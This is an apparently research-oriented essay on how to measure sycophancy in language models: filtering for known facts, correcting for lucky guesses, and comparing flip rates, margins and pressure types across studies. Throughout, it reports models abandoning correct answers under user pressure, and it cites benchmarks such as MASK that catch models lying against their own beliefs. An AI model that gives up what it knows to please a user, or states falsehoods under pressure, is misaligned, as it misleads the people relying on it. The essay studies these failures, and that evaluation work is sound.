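Tests of GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash suggest that large commercial models can also verify some answers they can't produce. The tests covered stock index prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024, and the models showed this gap on some of the less widely reported events. This evidence is less direct than the training experiment, because outsiders don't know how often each fact appeared in the models' training data.

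Recognition also has a weakness as a test of knowledge. When Davidson and colleagues retrained models on a new answer to an old question, the models began to write the new answer but still accepted the old one. If a country moved its capital, for example, a retrained model could name the new capital every time and still say that the old one was correct. Its free-form answers would then be the better guide to what it had most recently learned.

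The wording of the question also affects which facts a model can produce. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They count a fact as encoded if the model can supply it after reading the passage that originally preceded it. They count it as known only if the model can also answer four questions about it, two of which reverse the direction of the fact. For example, a model may be able to say where Oasis played its first gig, but not which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

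The leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, encoded 95–98% of the facts, but without written reasoning they failed to recall 25–33%. When models reasoned before answering, they recalled 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly. Models did worse on reversed questions than on direct ones when answering in their own words, but recognised the right answer among options equally well for both. Models may have inferred some of the encoded facts from the passage, although Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude answers that a model could guess from it.

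A free-form check with a single wording and no reasoning will therefore miss some facts that the model could produce under other conditions. Whether this is a flaw depends on the researcher's claim. A model that can recognise Canberra but never name it still has a preference that a user might overturn in a two-option test. But if the claim is that pressure made the model abandon an answer it would otherwise have given in conversation, discarding the question is correct.

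### Guesses among a few plausible answers

The check can also be too lenient, especially when there are few plausible answers. If a model guesses blindly among n equally likely answers, it passes with probability

1 − (1 − 1/n)^20.

A model guessing at random has a 9.5% chance of giving the right answer at least once in 20 attempts if there are 200 equally likely answers, 64% if there are 20 and 98.8% if there are five. A model that knows the names of five Australian cities, including Canberra, but nothing else about them would therefore almost always name Canberra at least once. Gekhman and colleagues left questions about capitals out of their study because there are only about 200 capitals to guess from, compared with billions of possible spouses.

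A higher threshold would exclude most such guesses, because a model choosing evenly among five cities is right only about four times out of 20. It would not exclude a guess that the model makes every time. A model that always names a country's largest city will correctly answer "Paris" for France 20 times out of 20, and will wrongly answer "Sydney" for Australia just as often. Repeated success on one question shows that the model's answer is stable, but not how the model arrived at it.

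Many researchers grade knowledge by the share of right answers instead of using a single cutoff. A common starting point is SliCK, a scheme that Gekhman and colleagues introduced in 2024. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter* (2025) uses a version with three levels. A fact is "highly known" if the model answers correctly with every set of solved examples in the prompt, "maybe known" if it sometimes does, and "unknown" if it never does.

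*When to Trust Context* (2025) samples 32 answers per question at a temperature of 0.5. It classifies a fact as highly known if at least 85% of the answers are right, maybe known if at least 30% are, and weakly known if fewer are right but at least one is. For example, a model that correctly names the winner of the 1974 World Series in six of 32 answers knows it weakly. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) requires right answers in at least 80% of 50 samples, along with a minimum margin.

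*Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) uses the rule most similar to the free-form check. It tested Llama 3.1 8B on the identifiers of terms in two biomedical vocabularies and counted one right answer in 50 as enough for "latent knowledge", with a further division at 10%. One right answer is better evidence for an identifier than for a capital city, because a model is unlikely to guess a long identifier.

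A model can count as knowing a fact under one of these standards but not under another. If it names Canberra as Australia's capital in 15% of its attempts, it knows the capital weakly by the rule in *When to Trust Context* and is in the upper group for latent knowledge. It would also pass the free-form check 96% of the time. But it does not know the capital by the standard of Calderon and colleagues, who require more than half of the answers to each question to be right.

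Wrong answers are also informative. *Decoding Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2025) divides unknown facts by how often the model repeats the same mistake. If the model wrongly answers "Mars" five times out of five, the fact is a "confident unknown", and if it names five different planets, the fact is an "unconfident unknown". A user who endorses Sydney is agreeing with a model that answers "Sydney" 20 times, but is giving a model that names 20 different cities the only information it has. The free-form check discards both questions, even though the two failures have different causes. This is appropriate when the aim is to measure corrupted knowledge.

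### Using options to check knowledge after a conversation

Some researchers instead measure sycophancy in conversation and use answer options to check what the model knows. In *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) did this with 6,914 questions that contain a false assumption, such as why swimming right after eating gives people dangerous stomach cramps. If the model rejected the assumption, a scripted user objected up to four times. The researchers counted the model as giving way once it endorsed the false claim.

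To rule out ignorance, they showed the model the false claim and its correction outside the conversation, in random order, and asked which was true. The model had to reply with A or B. Qwen2.5 14B chose the correction for 98.3% of the questions, and Qwen3.5 35B for 98.7%. A model that guessed at random would be right half the time. If every error comes from a blind guess between the two options, the earlier guessing formula puts the share of answers the model knows at twice its accuracy minus one.

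| Conversations | Qwen2.5 14B, right | Adjusted for guessing | Qwen3.5 35B, right | Adjusted for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 98.3% | 96.6% | 98.7% | 97.4% |
| Gave way in the first reply | 95.6% | 91.2% | 97.1% | 94.2% |
| Gave way at some point | 97.3% | 94.6% | 97.6% | 95.2% |
| Never gave way | 99.1% | 98.2% | 99.4% | 98.8% |

The 50% floor therefore weakens the result only slightly. Even among the 1,335 conversations in which Qwen2.5 14B gave way immediately, blind guessing would account for about 9% (117). Ignorance does seem to contribute a little, because the model chose the wrong statement in 4.4% of these conversations, compared with 1.1% of those in which its first reply rejected the false claim.

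As with the neutral-margin filter, a weaker model would pass more facts by luck, such as the half-billion-parameter model that *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) uses to select known facts. If a small model got 70% of two-way judgements right and all its errors came from guessing, 43% of the facts it passed would be lucky guesses. At 98.3% accuracy, the share would be 1.7%.

A bigger problem for Ustaomeroglu and Qu is that the real floor may be above 50%, because one option is always a misconception and the other its correction, and the correction may be easy to spot from its wording. Results on TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions, provide some evidence for this. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, a 4-billion-parameter model trained on similar items reached 83% on a two-option version without ever seeing the questions. However,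 some of that score may reflect knowledge, and the models in the conversation study had no such training.

If the share of right answers without knowledge is g, the adjusted share of known facts is

K = (A − g)/(1 − g).

If g is 83%, the figure for Qwen2.5 14B's immediate failures falls from 91% to 74%. Researchers could estimate g by adding pairs in which the original claim is true and the "correction" is false but written in the same style. If the model also chose these false corrections, its high score would partly reflect the way corrections are worded. Showing every pair in both orders, as Chen and colleagues do, would detect a preference for a letter but not a preference for that wording.

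The options also reveal the correction, which the model had to think of for itself in the conversation. This matters less when the model rejected the false claim before giving way, because its own earlier words are better evidence of knowledge than its choice between two statements. Qwen2.5 14B gave way after rejecting the false claim at least once in 1,825 conversations, and Qwen3.5 35B did so in 1,723. In the swimming example, the model called the danger a common myth in its first reply, then gave way in its fifth.

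When the model accepted the false assumption in its first reply, the two-option test is the only evidence that it knew the assumption was false. It may have recognised the correction only when it saw it, as the models in *The Future of Facts* recognised answers they could not produce. The user had not yet objected, so the model may also have just missed the mistake. For these conversations, a neutral question without options, such as "Is it dangerous to swim right after eating?", would better test whether the model could have corrected the user.

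## What the two checks keep and discard together

De Marez and colleagues keep an item only if the model prefers the truth to the bait and can also supply the answer without options. These are different abilities, so a model can pass one check and fail the other. For the Australian item with the bait Sydney, the possible outcomes are:

| | Writes "Canberra" at least once in 20 attempts | Never writes "Canberra" |
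|---|---|---|
| Prefers Canberra to Sydney | Kept: the model probably knows the capital | Discarded: it may recognise the answer, rule out Sydney, prefer the wording or be lucky |
| Prefers Sydney to Canberra | Discarded: it knows the capital weakly, or cannot match answers to letters | Discarded: it has no idea, or believes the capital is Sydney |

The items that pass only the neutral-margin filter include many lucky guesses, but also some real knowledge. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (Tang and Khanna, 2026) tested two 32-billion-parameter reasoning models on questions they could not answer unaided. When a user suggested an answer, QwQ-32B agreed 82% of the time if it was right and 58% if it was false. A version of DeepSeek-R1 agreed 81% and 45% of the time. These gaps of 24 and 36 points suggest that the models recognised some of the right answers,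 although Tang and Khanna describe the two kinds of suggestion as indistinguishable to the models.

An item can pass the free-form check but fail the neutral-margin filter when the model writes "Canberra" in 2 of 20 attempts and "Sydney" in the other 18. A small model that knows the capital but confuses the option letters gets the same result.

### An invented example with 1,000 items

In an invented example, a model takes a test of 1,000 different questions and knows the answers to 600. Those 600 pass both checks, and the model changes its answer on 20% of them under pressure from a user. Of the 400 questions it doesn't know, 200 pass the neutral-margin filter by luck, and the model changes its answer on 80% of those because it has little to go on except the user's claim.

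Without a filter, a researcher would count 480 wrong answers under pressure. Only 120 of these are on known items. The rest comprise 160 on unknown items that flipped and 200 on items where the model preferred the bait from the start, assuming it still prefers it under pressure.

The margin filter removes those 200 items but keeps the 200 lucky ones. If the model correctly answers an unknown question in 2% of free-form attempts, it has a 33% chance of doing so at least once in 20 attempts, since 1 − 0.98^20 ≈ 0.33. Adding the free-form check therefore leaves about 66 of the lucky items.

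| Rule | Known items kept | Unknown items kept | Share known | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin filter alone | 600 | 200 | 75% | 35% |
| Margin filter and 1 right answer in 20 | 600 | 66 | 90% | 26% |
| Margin filter and 10 right answers in 20 | 600 | almost 0 | almost 100% | 20% |

The flip rate in each row follows from

measured rate = f_known + u × (f_unknown − f_known),

where f_known and f_unknown are the flip rates of the two groups and u is the share of unknown items among those kept. With the margin filter alone, u is 0.25 and the measured rate is 20% + 0.25 × 60% = 35%. A filter therefore matters most when the model knows few of the answers and gives way much more easily on the rest.

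The middle row assumes that unknown items that pass the margin filter are no more likely than other unknown items to pass the free-form check. They probably are more likely, because models tend to favor familiar names in both. A model that has often read "Canberra" and rarely "Wollongong" may both prefer "Canberra" as an option and write it more often as a guess. Suppose that the 200 lucky items have a 4% chance of a right answer per attempt and the other 200 unknown items have none, which keeps the average at 2%. Then 56% of the lucky items (112) pass the free-form check instead of 33%, so the share of known items falls to 84% and the flip rate rises to 29%.

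Requiring 10 right answers would still remove almost all of these. It would not remove a correct guess that the model makes every time, such as naming a country's largest city as its capital. If 40 of the unknown items were guessed this way and flipped as easily as the rest, they would pass both checks at any threshold. Under the strictest rule in the table, 94% of the kept items would then be known, and the flip rate would be 24%.

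### A stricter joint rule

*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* combines two requirements under a neutral prompt. The true answer's log-probability must exceed that of the next most likely answer by at least 1.0, and at least 80% of 50 sampled answers must be right. This margin is harder to pass than De Marez and colleagues' truth margin because the true answer must beat every alternative, not just one chosen bait.

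The two requirements overlap heavily. The paper defines both on the same distribution of answers and samples at a temperature of 1, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. If the true answer has a probability of at least 0.8, no other answer can have more than 0.2, so the margin is at least ln 4, or about 1.4. The margin requirement mainly removes questions that reach 80% correct by luck. If the model is right 70% of the time on a question, it has an 8% chance of getting at least 40 of 50 samples right, but its margin is only 0.85 if its wrong answers are all the same. The sampling requirement also discards some questions that the model answers well, because a model that is right exactly 80% of the time gets at least 40 samples right only 58% of the time.

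With this filter, Qwen3-30B agreed with almost none of the users' false claims. The paper says the model "trivially answers correctly" because of the filter and the balance of true and false claims. This suited the paper's purpose of raising and lowering different kinds of agreement by changing the model's internal activations, but rates near zero would make it hard to compare models' resistance to pressure.

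But the filter alone can't guarantee a low rate, since it tests the model without the user's claim. Chen and colleagues selected questions that a model kept answering correctly when the options were swapped, and a wrong opinion still changed Llama 3.1 8B's answer to 32.8% of them. That figure counts a question if any of the wrong opinions tried on it changed the answer. Under a challenge that named no answer, Gemma 2 9B changed its answer to only 0.8% of its questions, which left 12 usable examples. The near-zero result in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* is probably due in large part to its easy questions, such as 18 − 12, and its mild pressure.

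The paper also tested the same model on a harder set of questions about common misconceptions, without the knowledge filter, and 49.8% of its answers agreed with the user's misinformation. The difference from zero doesn't measure the filter's effect, because the questions and the prompts changed too.

### Flip rates with and without a filter

De Marez and colleagues report flip rates only for the items they kept, so their results do not show how much the two filters changed the measured rate. The study by Pokharel and Agrawal, which challenged three models in six languages, allows a rough comparison. They keep every trial and sort it by whether the model's first answer was right and whether it changed under pressure:

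| | Keeps its answer | Changes its answer |
|---|---|---|
| First answer right | Robust | True sycophancy |
| First answer wrong | Honest uncertainty | Uninformed deference |

"Honest uncertainty" is a generous name for the third group, since a model that stands by a wrong answer may be certain of it.

Each model faced 100 questions in each language from each dataset, with four kinds of challenge, for 2,400 trials per dataset. Readers can use the share of trials in each cell to calculate how often a model changed its answer, with and without a filter on first answers.

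| Model and dataset | All trials | First answer right | First answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, TruthfulQA | 65% | 49% | 79% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GlobalMMLU | 74% | 64% | 85% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, TruthfulQA | 50% | 36% | 74% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, GlobalMMLU | 52% | 44% | 68% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, TruthfulQA | 31% | 21% | 64% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, GlobalMMLU | 33% | 23% | 69% |

Keeping only the right first answers lowers the rate by 9 to 16 points. This filter is weaker than either of De Marez and colleagues' checks, because one right answer to a multiple-choice question is enough to pass it. The earlier formula for guessing can be used to estimate how many lucky guesses pass. GlobalMMLU has four options per question, and Llama was right on about 50% of the questions. If it guessed blindly whenever it didn't know the answer, a third of its right answers were lucky. If it then changed those lucky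 answers as often as its wrong ones, its rate on the questions it knew was about 54% instead of 64%. For GPT-5.4 mini, the same correction lowers the rate only from 23% to 19%, because the model knew more of the answers.

This correction needs no further filter, but both its assumptions are rough. A wrong first answer may come from a firm misconception, which could be harder to change than a guess. The challenges also didn't endorse a particular false answer, and a test that does could give different rates.

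Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) report rates with and without a filter in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, but they filter by certainty instead of correctness. They gave seven models questions on medicine, economics and business, and sampled each model's answer up to 100 times. A model counted as certain on a question if all its samples agreed. After the model chose one of four options, they suggested a fifth, which was always wrong, and asked whether it would switch.

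Excluding uncertain answers lowered the average switch rate from 31.3% to 29.0% on diagnosis questions and from 12.6% to 10.1% on economics questions. These changes are small, even though some models switched much more often when they were uncertain. On economics, Llama 3.3 70B switched on 77.2% of the questions it was uncertain about and 7.0% of the others. Its overall rate was only 9.9% because it was uncertain about roughly 4% of the questions.

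Guo and colleagues call switching despite certainty "pure sycophancy". But a model that wrongly answers "Sydney" 100 times out of 100 also counts as certain, and if it then switches to Melbourne, it hasn't abandoned a correct answer. Their comparison therefore suggests that a good deal of switching remains after uncertain answers are filtered out, but it doesn't show how often models gave up correct answers they knew.

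Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, found something similar with 240 short moral stories, for which they assumed no correct verdict. They compared each conversation with a control that was identical except for the user's objection. For Claude Sonnet 5, a fairly confident contrary opinion raised the rate of changed verdicts by 25.5 percentage points, and by 17.5 points on the stories where 21 earlier verdicts had all agreed.

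### Does competence go with more sycophancy?

Sorting trials into four cells can create a misleading correlation. Pokharel and Agrawal report that models tended to be more sycophantic in languages where they were more accurate, with correlations of 0.62 to 0.83 across the six languages. True sycophancy as a share of all trials equals accuracy multiplied by the fraction of right answers that the model changes, so it rises with accuracy even if that fraction stays the same. For Llama on TruthfulQA, accuracy correlates at 0.97 with the share of all trials, but at only 0.64 with the fraction of right answers changed.

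Pokharel and Agrawal say they used the rate among right answers, which avoids this problem. Lucky guesses would then tend to hide a positive correlation, because they make up more of the right answers in low-accuracy languages, and models probably change guesses more readily.

However, the accuracies and rates printed in the paper do not reproduce its correlations. For TruthfulQA and GlobalMMLU respectively, they give 0.64 and 0.43 for Llama, 0.73 and 0.80 for Qwen, and 0.807 and −0.15 for GPT-5.4 mini. The paper reports 0.83 for GPT-5.4 mini on GlobalMMLU. With only six languages, a correlation has to reach 0.811 to be significant at the 5% level, and none of the recalculated values does.

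The paper also estimates the odds of true sycophancy at different levels of competence, and finds that they clearly rise with competence in only one of six cases. For GPT-5.4 mini on GlobalMMLU, the estimated odds fall as competence rises. Arithmetic therefore doesn't fully explain the positive correlations, but the evidence that competence itself increases sycophancy is weak.

### The facts that remain

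A strict filter also changes which knowledge the test covers. In the invented example, suppose the model reliably gives 450 of its 600 known answers, and 10% of these flip. It gives the other 150 in only a quarter of free-form attempts, and 50% of those 150 answers flip. The flip rate for all known items is still 20%.

Requiring 10 right answers in 20 removes the unknown items, but it also removes all but about two of the 150 shaky ones. The measured flip rate falls to 10%, half the true rate for known items. A researcher who applied this rate to everything the model knows would overestimate its resistance.

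The researcher could avoid choosing a threshold by applying only the margin filter and reporting the flip rate by the number of right free-form answers:

| Right answers in 20 attempts | Items | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 134 | 80% |
| 1–9 | 214 | 59% |
| 10–20 | 452 | 10% |

The middle row mixes lucky guesses with weakly known facts, and the counts alone can't separate them. But the table shows that the low rate of 10% applies only to facts the model can readily produce. De Marez and colleagues could make such a table for the questions they kept. The median for those questions was 19 right answers in 20, so their overall results mostly describe facts the models know well.

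### Different items for different models

Filtering separately for each model can also reverse a ranking. Suppose the filter keeps 400 easy items for a weak model, which flips on 10% of them. For a strong model, it keeps the same 400 items and 400 harder ones, and the model flips on 5% of the easy items and 30% of the harder ones. The strong model's overall rate is 17.5%, so it looks less robust than the weak model even though it flips less often on the items they share.

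De Marez and colleagues avoid this by comparing two models only on the items that both retain, which they call the matched intersection. Their comparison of 23 pairs of base and instruction-tuned models has 28,704 paired observations. Each item appears under eight kinds of pressure, so these observations cover 3,588 combinations of an item and a model pair, an average of 156 items per pair.

Since these items come from only 87 questions, many of the observations are not independent. If a model knows the capital of Australia well, it will probably resist several baits and several kinds of pressure. De Marez and colleagues allow for this by resampling whole questions when they calculate uncertainty. Their 95% interval for the difference in flip rates is 3.7 points wide, but it would be only about 1.3 points wide if they treated all 28,704 observations as independent.

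Testing two models on the same items does not ensure that they know those items equally well. If a strong model knows an answer and a weak one prefers it by luck, the item passes the margin filter for both. The weak model may then flip more often on the shared items because it knows fewer of them, even if it is just as likely to keep the answers it does know. The free-form check reduces this problem, but a threshold of one right answer is least effective for the weaker model. Shared items also tend to be ones the weaker model can answer, so they provide little evidence of how the stronger model handles obscure facts.

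### Changes that need no pressure

A neutral margin depends partly on the prompt's wording. A filter that keeps items with a positive margin under one prompt favours items where that wording happened to help. Under another prompt, some of these margins will fall below zero through regression to the mean, even if that prompt applies no pressure. Items that would have moved from negative to positive can't offset these drops, because the filter has removed them.

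For items the model doesn't know, suppose that the margins under two neutral wordings follow bell curves centred on zero, with a correlation of r. Among the items that are positive under the first wording, the share that are negative under the second is

arccos(r)/π.

This is 14% with a correlation of 0.9 and 33% with a correlation of 0.5. Known items with large positive margins would hardly ever change sign.

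In the experiment by De Marez and colleagues, some control prompts added a statement about the user, such as being a professor, or offered a reward without naming an answer. Fewer than 1% of the items flipped under each of these controls, so adding text to the prompt explains very few of the flips under pressure. However, the controls kept the question and options the same, so they do not show whether the same items would pass the filter if the question were worded differently.

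The problem can be worse when researchers sample answers instead of measuring margins. Suppose a model answers "Canberra" 30% of the time and "Sydney" 70% of the time. If researchers draw one answer before the user's remark, 30% of questions with this split pass as correct. On a second, independent draw, 70% of those would change to "Sydney" even if the remark had no effect.

Huang and Zhang saw this tendency when they placed a model's less common verdict in the conversation as its previous answer. A user's contrary opinion then raised the rate of changed verdicts by 33 to 77 percentage points in nine of ten models, and the wording of the user's message made little difference. They conclude that models that change such answers are mostly returning to their usual verdict. Models changed an answer already in the conversation less often than two independent draws would differ. But even without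 any pressure, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed up to 26% of its answers in some arithmetic tasks.

A researcher can correct for this by rerunning the conversation without the user's objection, as Huang and Zhang did, and subtracting the changes that still occur. A researcher can also select items with one neutral wording and measure the starting margin with another, so that any fall caused by the selection happens before the pressure prompt.

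### Keeping every item

Several other studies keep every item and report what happens to each kind of first answer. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) asks each question without an opinion, with a correct opinion and with an incorrect one. It reports changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right under both kinds of opinion. If a right answer becomes wrong after the user endorsed the right answer, the model was not deferring to the user, so the frequency of such changes roughly indicates how unstable the answers are.

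*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) uses the questions that a correctness filter would discard. On questions the model first answered correctly, the paper measures how often the model abandons its answer after an objection that adds no new information. On questions the model first answered wrongly, the paper supplies evidence and measures how often the model corrects itself. A model that never changes its answer would get a perfect score on the first measure and fail the second.

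A researcher can also include an answer option for uncertainty. In *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026), models had to answer "Yes", "No" or "Uncertain". The paper treats a change to the user's false belief as consistent with sycophancy whether the model first answered correctly or "Uncertain", but it reports the two changes separately. Only a change from a correct answer can be corrupted knowledge. The "Uncertain" option should prevent some lucky guesses, provided that the model chooses it when it would otherwise guess.

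*The MASK Benchmark* (2025) tests whether a model lies by comparing its statements with its own beliefs instead of the true answers. It gives the model a prompt designed to make it lie, and also asks about the same claim three times without that pressure. If the neutral answers are consistent, they count as the model's belief. A statement made under pressure counts as a lie if it contradicts that belief. The benchmark measures accuracy separately, by comparing the belief with the truth.

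Suppose that, without pressure, a model always says the capital of Australia is Sydney. If it repeats this under pressure, MASK counts it as honest but inaccurate. A filter for correct answers would have discarded the item, and an unfiltered count of wrong answers would have included it as a failure. Tang and Khanna apply the same principle when they grade deception, counting a false statement as an honest error if the model also makes it in the neutral context.

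MASK's belief test can still count a guess as a belief. A model that is equally likely to give either of two answers will give the same one three times in a quarter of cases. When the answers are inconsistent, MASK records that the model has no belief and keeps the item in the total. Every model is therefore scored on the same items, but a model with fewer beliefs can lie on fewer of them. For example, a model that has beliefs on 90% of the items and lies on 30% of those has a total lie rate of 27%. A model that has beliefs on 50% of the items and lies on 40% of those has a total lie rate of 20%, even though it lies more often when it has a belief.

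In one of MASK's six categories, the prompt supplies the facts and then encourages the model to give the user a false account. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) explains that this category therefore needs no questions about the model's beliefs. Supplying the facts largely rules out ignorance as the cause of a false answer, but it means the category tests whether the model accurately reports facts it has just read rather than facts it learned in training.

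The alternative that takes the least work is to check knowledge only after a failure. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025) took cases in which models had failed to point out a false assumption in a user's question, then asked them directly whether the assumption was true or false. The models correctly called it false in 51–75% of cases, which the paper takes as evidence that they knew it was false and went along with it anyway. But if the wrong answers were all blind guesses, about as many of the right answers were lucky guesses, and the models knew the answer in only 2–50% of these cases. Every assumption was false, so a general tendency to answer "false" would also have raised the score. Mixing in true assumptions would expose that tendency. Asking the same question about the false assumptions that models had pointed out would show whether they knew less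 in the cases where they failed.

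## What a failure on a filtered item shows

An item that passes both checks can still end in a wrong answer. The model prefers Canberra to Sydney under the neutral prompt and can name Canberra without options, but when a user says "I am very sure it is Sydney", it prefers Sydney. De Marez and colleagues call this change a *flip*. In terms of the truth margin, a flip requires

S_0 > 0 and S_t < 0.

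The *push* is the size of the change in the margin, S_t − S_0. In a flip, the margin falls from above zero to below it, so a flip occurs only when the push towards the bait is larger than the truth margin. In the following example, a user's remark pushes the model equally far on two items.

| Item | S_0 | Push towards the bait | S_t | Share of the truth before | Share of the truth after | Flip? |
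|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra or Sydney | 2 | 3 | −1 | 88% | 27% | yes |
| Ottawa or Toronto | 4 | 3 | +1 | 98% | 73% | no |

A low flip rate can therefore mean that pressure barely moves a model, or that the model started with large margins. To separate the two, De Marez and colleagues compare two models on an item that both retain. If ΔS stands for S_t − S_0, then

S_t(model 2) − S_t(model 1) = [S_0(model 2) − S_0(model 1)] + [ΔS(model 2) − ΔS(model 1)].

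The first bracket is the difference in truth margins. The second is the difference in sensitivity to pressure, and it is positive if model 2 moves less towards the bait. Suppose model 1 starts with a margin of 2 and pressure moves it 3 towards the bait, leaving it at −1, while model 2 starts with a margin of 8 and moves 5, leaving it at +3. The final margins differ by 4, with +6 from the starting margins and −2 from sensitivity. Model 2 keeps the right answer because of its larger starting margin, even though the pressure moved it further.

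### Flip rates in 56 models

De Marez and colleagues applied this to their 56 open-weight models, from six families and with 0.3 to 32 billion parameters. They added 13 statements to each retained item, one at a time: the eight endorsements of the bait and five controls that endorse nothing. This gave about 147,000 observations.

| Added statement | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| An expert endorses the bait | 55% |
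| A random person endorses the bait | 46% |
| The user believes the bait, at four levels from very unsure to very sure | 17%, 24%, 34%, 47% |
| A bribe for choosing the bait | 33% |
| A majority endorses the bait | 21% |
| Controls: the user's role, or a reward for no particular answer | under 1% each |

Most models ranked the statements in a similar order, with a median rank correlation of 0.93 between a single model's ranking and the overall ranking. A researcher who tests only one kind of pressure could therefore report anything from 17% to 55% for the same models.

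Instruction tuning lowered the flip rate from 23.3% to 16.3% on items retained for both versions of a model. The improvement came from larger margins, with the median margin rising by 10.75. In raw logits, the same statements pushed the tuned models further towards the bait (the median difference in sensitivity was −2.67).

Both numbers partly reflect the scale of the logits. If instruction tuning only multiplied every logit by four, a margin of 2 and a push of 1 would become 8 and 4. The decomposition would show a gain of 6 in margin and a loss of 3 in sensitivity, but the same items would flip. De Marez and colleagues therefore also divide each model's values by the standard deviation of its truth margins. The gain in margin is then 1.10 standard deviations and the difference in sensitivity is 0.15, which is too small to distinguish from zero once they allow for variation between models.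 Pure rescaling would have reduced both to zero, so scale alone doesn't explain the larger margins.

They still treat the raw gain of 10.75 as the relevant measure of protection because flips occur in raw logits. But the normalised gain is better evidence, since a flip depends only on the sign of the margin, which rescaling doesn't change. They also suggest that training a model to be less overconfident could weaken its resistance to sycophancy. Dividing all logits by a constant would not have this effect, because it would shrink margins and pushes equally and change no flips. Training would weaken resistance only if it shrank margins more than pushes, which they did not test.

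The fall of 7 points also depends on which models the researchers chose. When they resample the 87 questions, the 95% interval runs from 5.2 to 8.9 points. When they resample the 23 pairs of models instead, they cannot rule out that instruction tuning has an average effect of zero, because the effect varies with model size. The tuned version was reliably more robust above 7 billion parameters, but results were mixed among smaller models. Where tuning made small models worse, their flip rates under the most effective statement rose by a median of 42 points, compared with a median fall of 9 points where it helped.

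Medians can also miss changes near zero, where answers flip. Under bribery, the typical item ended with a margin 7.19 higher in the tuned model, but the flip rate fell by only 0.7 percentage points. Tuning prevented 327 flips and caused 301 new ones among 3,588 observations. It lowered the flip rate by 9.1 points when the user stated a belief and by 6.3 points when the statement cited other people.

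Size has a similar hidden effect on base models. Their flip rates show no clear trend with size at a given level of margin, but on 81% of items, the largest base model in a family ended with a higher margin under pressure than the smallest. The median gain in truth margin was 2.88, partly offset by greater sensitivity (−0.85). In instruction-tuned models, the truth margin rose by 7.68, lower sensitivity added 1.44, and flip rates fell clearly with size.

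### Comparing models at equal margins

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* makes much the same separation in 13 versions of 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, from the base model through the stages of training to the released model. The paper measures the lead of the right answer over one randomly chosen wrong option, then adds a suggestion such as "I think the answer is B" and measures how much of the lead disappears. It also sorts the items each model answers correctly into fifths by the size of the lead.

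Within each model, the suggestion's push differed by at most a factor of two or three between the fifths, while the lead grew several-fold. Flips were therefore common in the lowest fifth and rare in the highest. Post-training increased the typical lead by a factor of two to twenty. The released models flipped less often than their base versions, even though the suggestion pushed them at least as much, which agrees with De Marez and colleagues' result. Comparing models on items whose leads fall in the same band avoids rewarding a model merely for having large leads.

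A large margin gave much less protection against switching in conversation. When "I think the answer is B" came before the question, the post-trained models switched on 12–52% of the items they knew. When a user wrote the same sentence after the model had answered, they switched on 61–100%. The post-trained versions of OLMo-2 switched on every item in their highest fifth by margin, while Qwen2.5 Instruct switched on only about a quarter. De Marez and colleagues put the claim and the question in a single prompt, so their flip rates may greatly understate how often the same models would switch in a conversation.

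The paper calls the switching "compliance" because models that weigh evidence should give up firmly held answers less readily. But a flip rate near 100% can't show that the lead had no effect, because a push of 20 would overturn a lead of 2 or 15, even in a model that treated the user's claim as evidence. To rule that out, the paper would need to report pushes in conversation, as it does for single prompts.

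### Does a flip require a speaker?

De Marez and colleagues' controls show that mentioning a professor causes almost no flips unless the prompt also endorses the bait. They did not include the opposite control, in which the prompt endorses the bait without attributing the endorsement to anyone.

Hu and Qu (2026) provide this control in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* for six instruction-tuned models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. Each model answered a multiple-choice question, read a block of inserted text and answered again. In the main condition, the text repeated "The answer is B" six times, where B was the wrong option the model had rated highest. Other conditions attributed the six lines to different people. The table covers seven datasets, and the middle column counts only answers that were right at first.

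| Inserted text | Right answers that became wrong | Average change in the bait's probability |
|---|---|---|
| A request to double-check | 10.3% | −0.02 |
| Six neutral reminders | 19.7% | −0.03 |
| Six claims from numbered persons | 57.4% | +0.20 |
| Six claims without a speaker | 66.5% | +0.21 |
| Six claims from named peers in a conversational tone | 66.8% | +0.29 |
| Six claims from a panel of experts | 79.4% | +0.37 |

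Compared with a request to double-check, the expert panel raised the rate of changed answers by 69 points, and the same claims without a speaker raised it by 56, about four fifths as much. Measured by the bait's probability, the claims without a speaker produced only 57% of the panel's effect. The rate of changed answers therefore understates the speaker's effect, because many answers had already changed without one.

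Copying a letter doesn't explain the result, since only 15.2% of right answers became wrong when the text endorsed a nonexistent option (E). Paraphrasing the six lines made almost no difference. In a test of two models with the options hidden, claims without a speaker still changed 75.4% of right answers, and the expert panel added only 2.1 points.

An implied speaker is harder to rule out, since a model could attribute an unsigned claim to the user. Hu and Qu address this by placing the claim in a "corrupted log", where it still changed 67.7% of right answers. In a separate test on two models, describing the six lines as an unrelated random string lowered the rate from 97.0% to 52.0%. This fits their suggestion that the models treat the text as evidence and give it more weight when it looks relevant. The same tendency can also help, since repeating the right answer without a speaker corrected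 63.1% of wrong first answers.

But some of the changes were probably not responses to the claim. Even when the inserted text repeated the right answer six times, 25.7% of right answers became wrong. Hu and Qu's main measure counts any change from right to wrong, including changes to an option that the text never mentioned.

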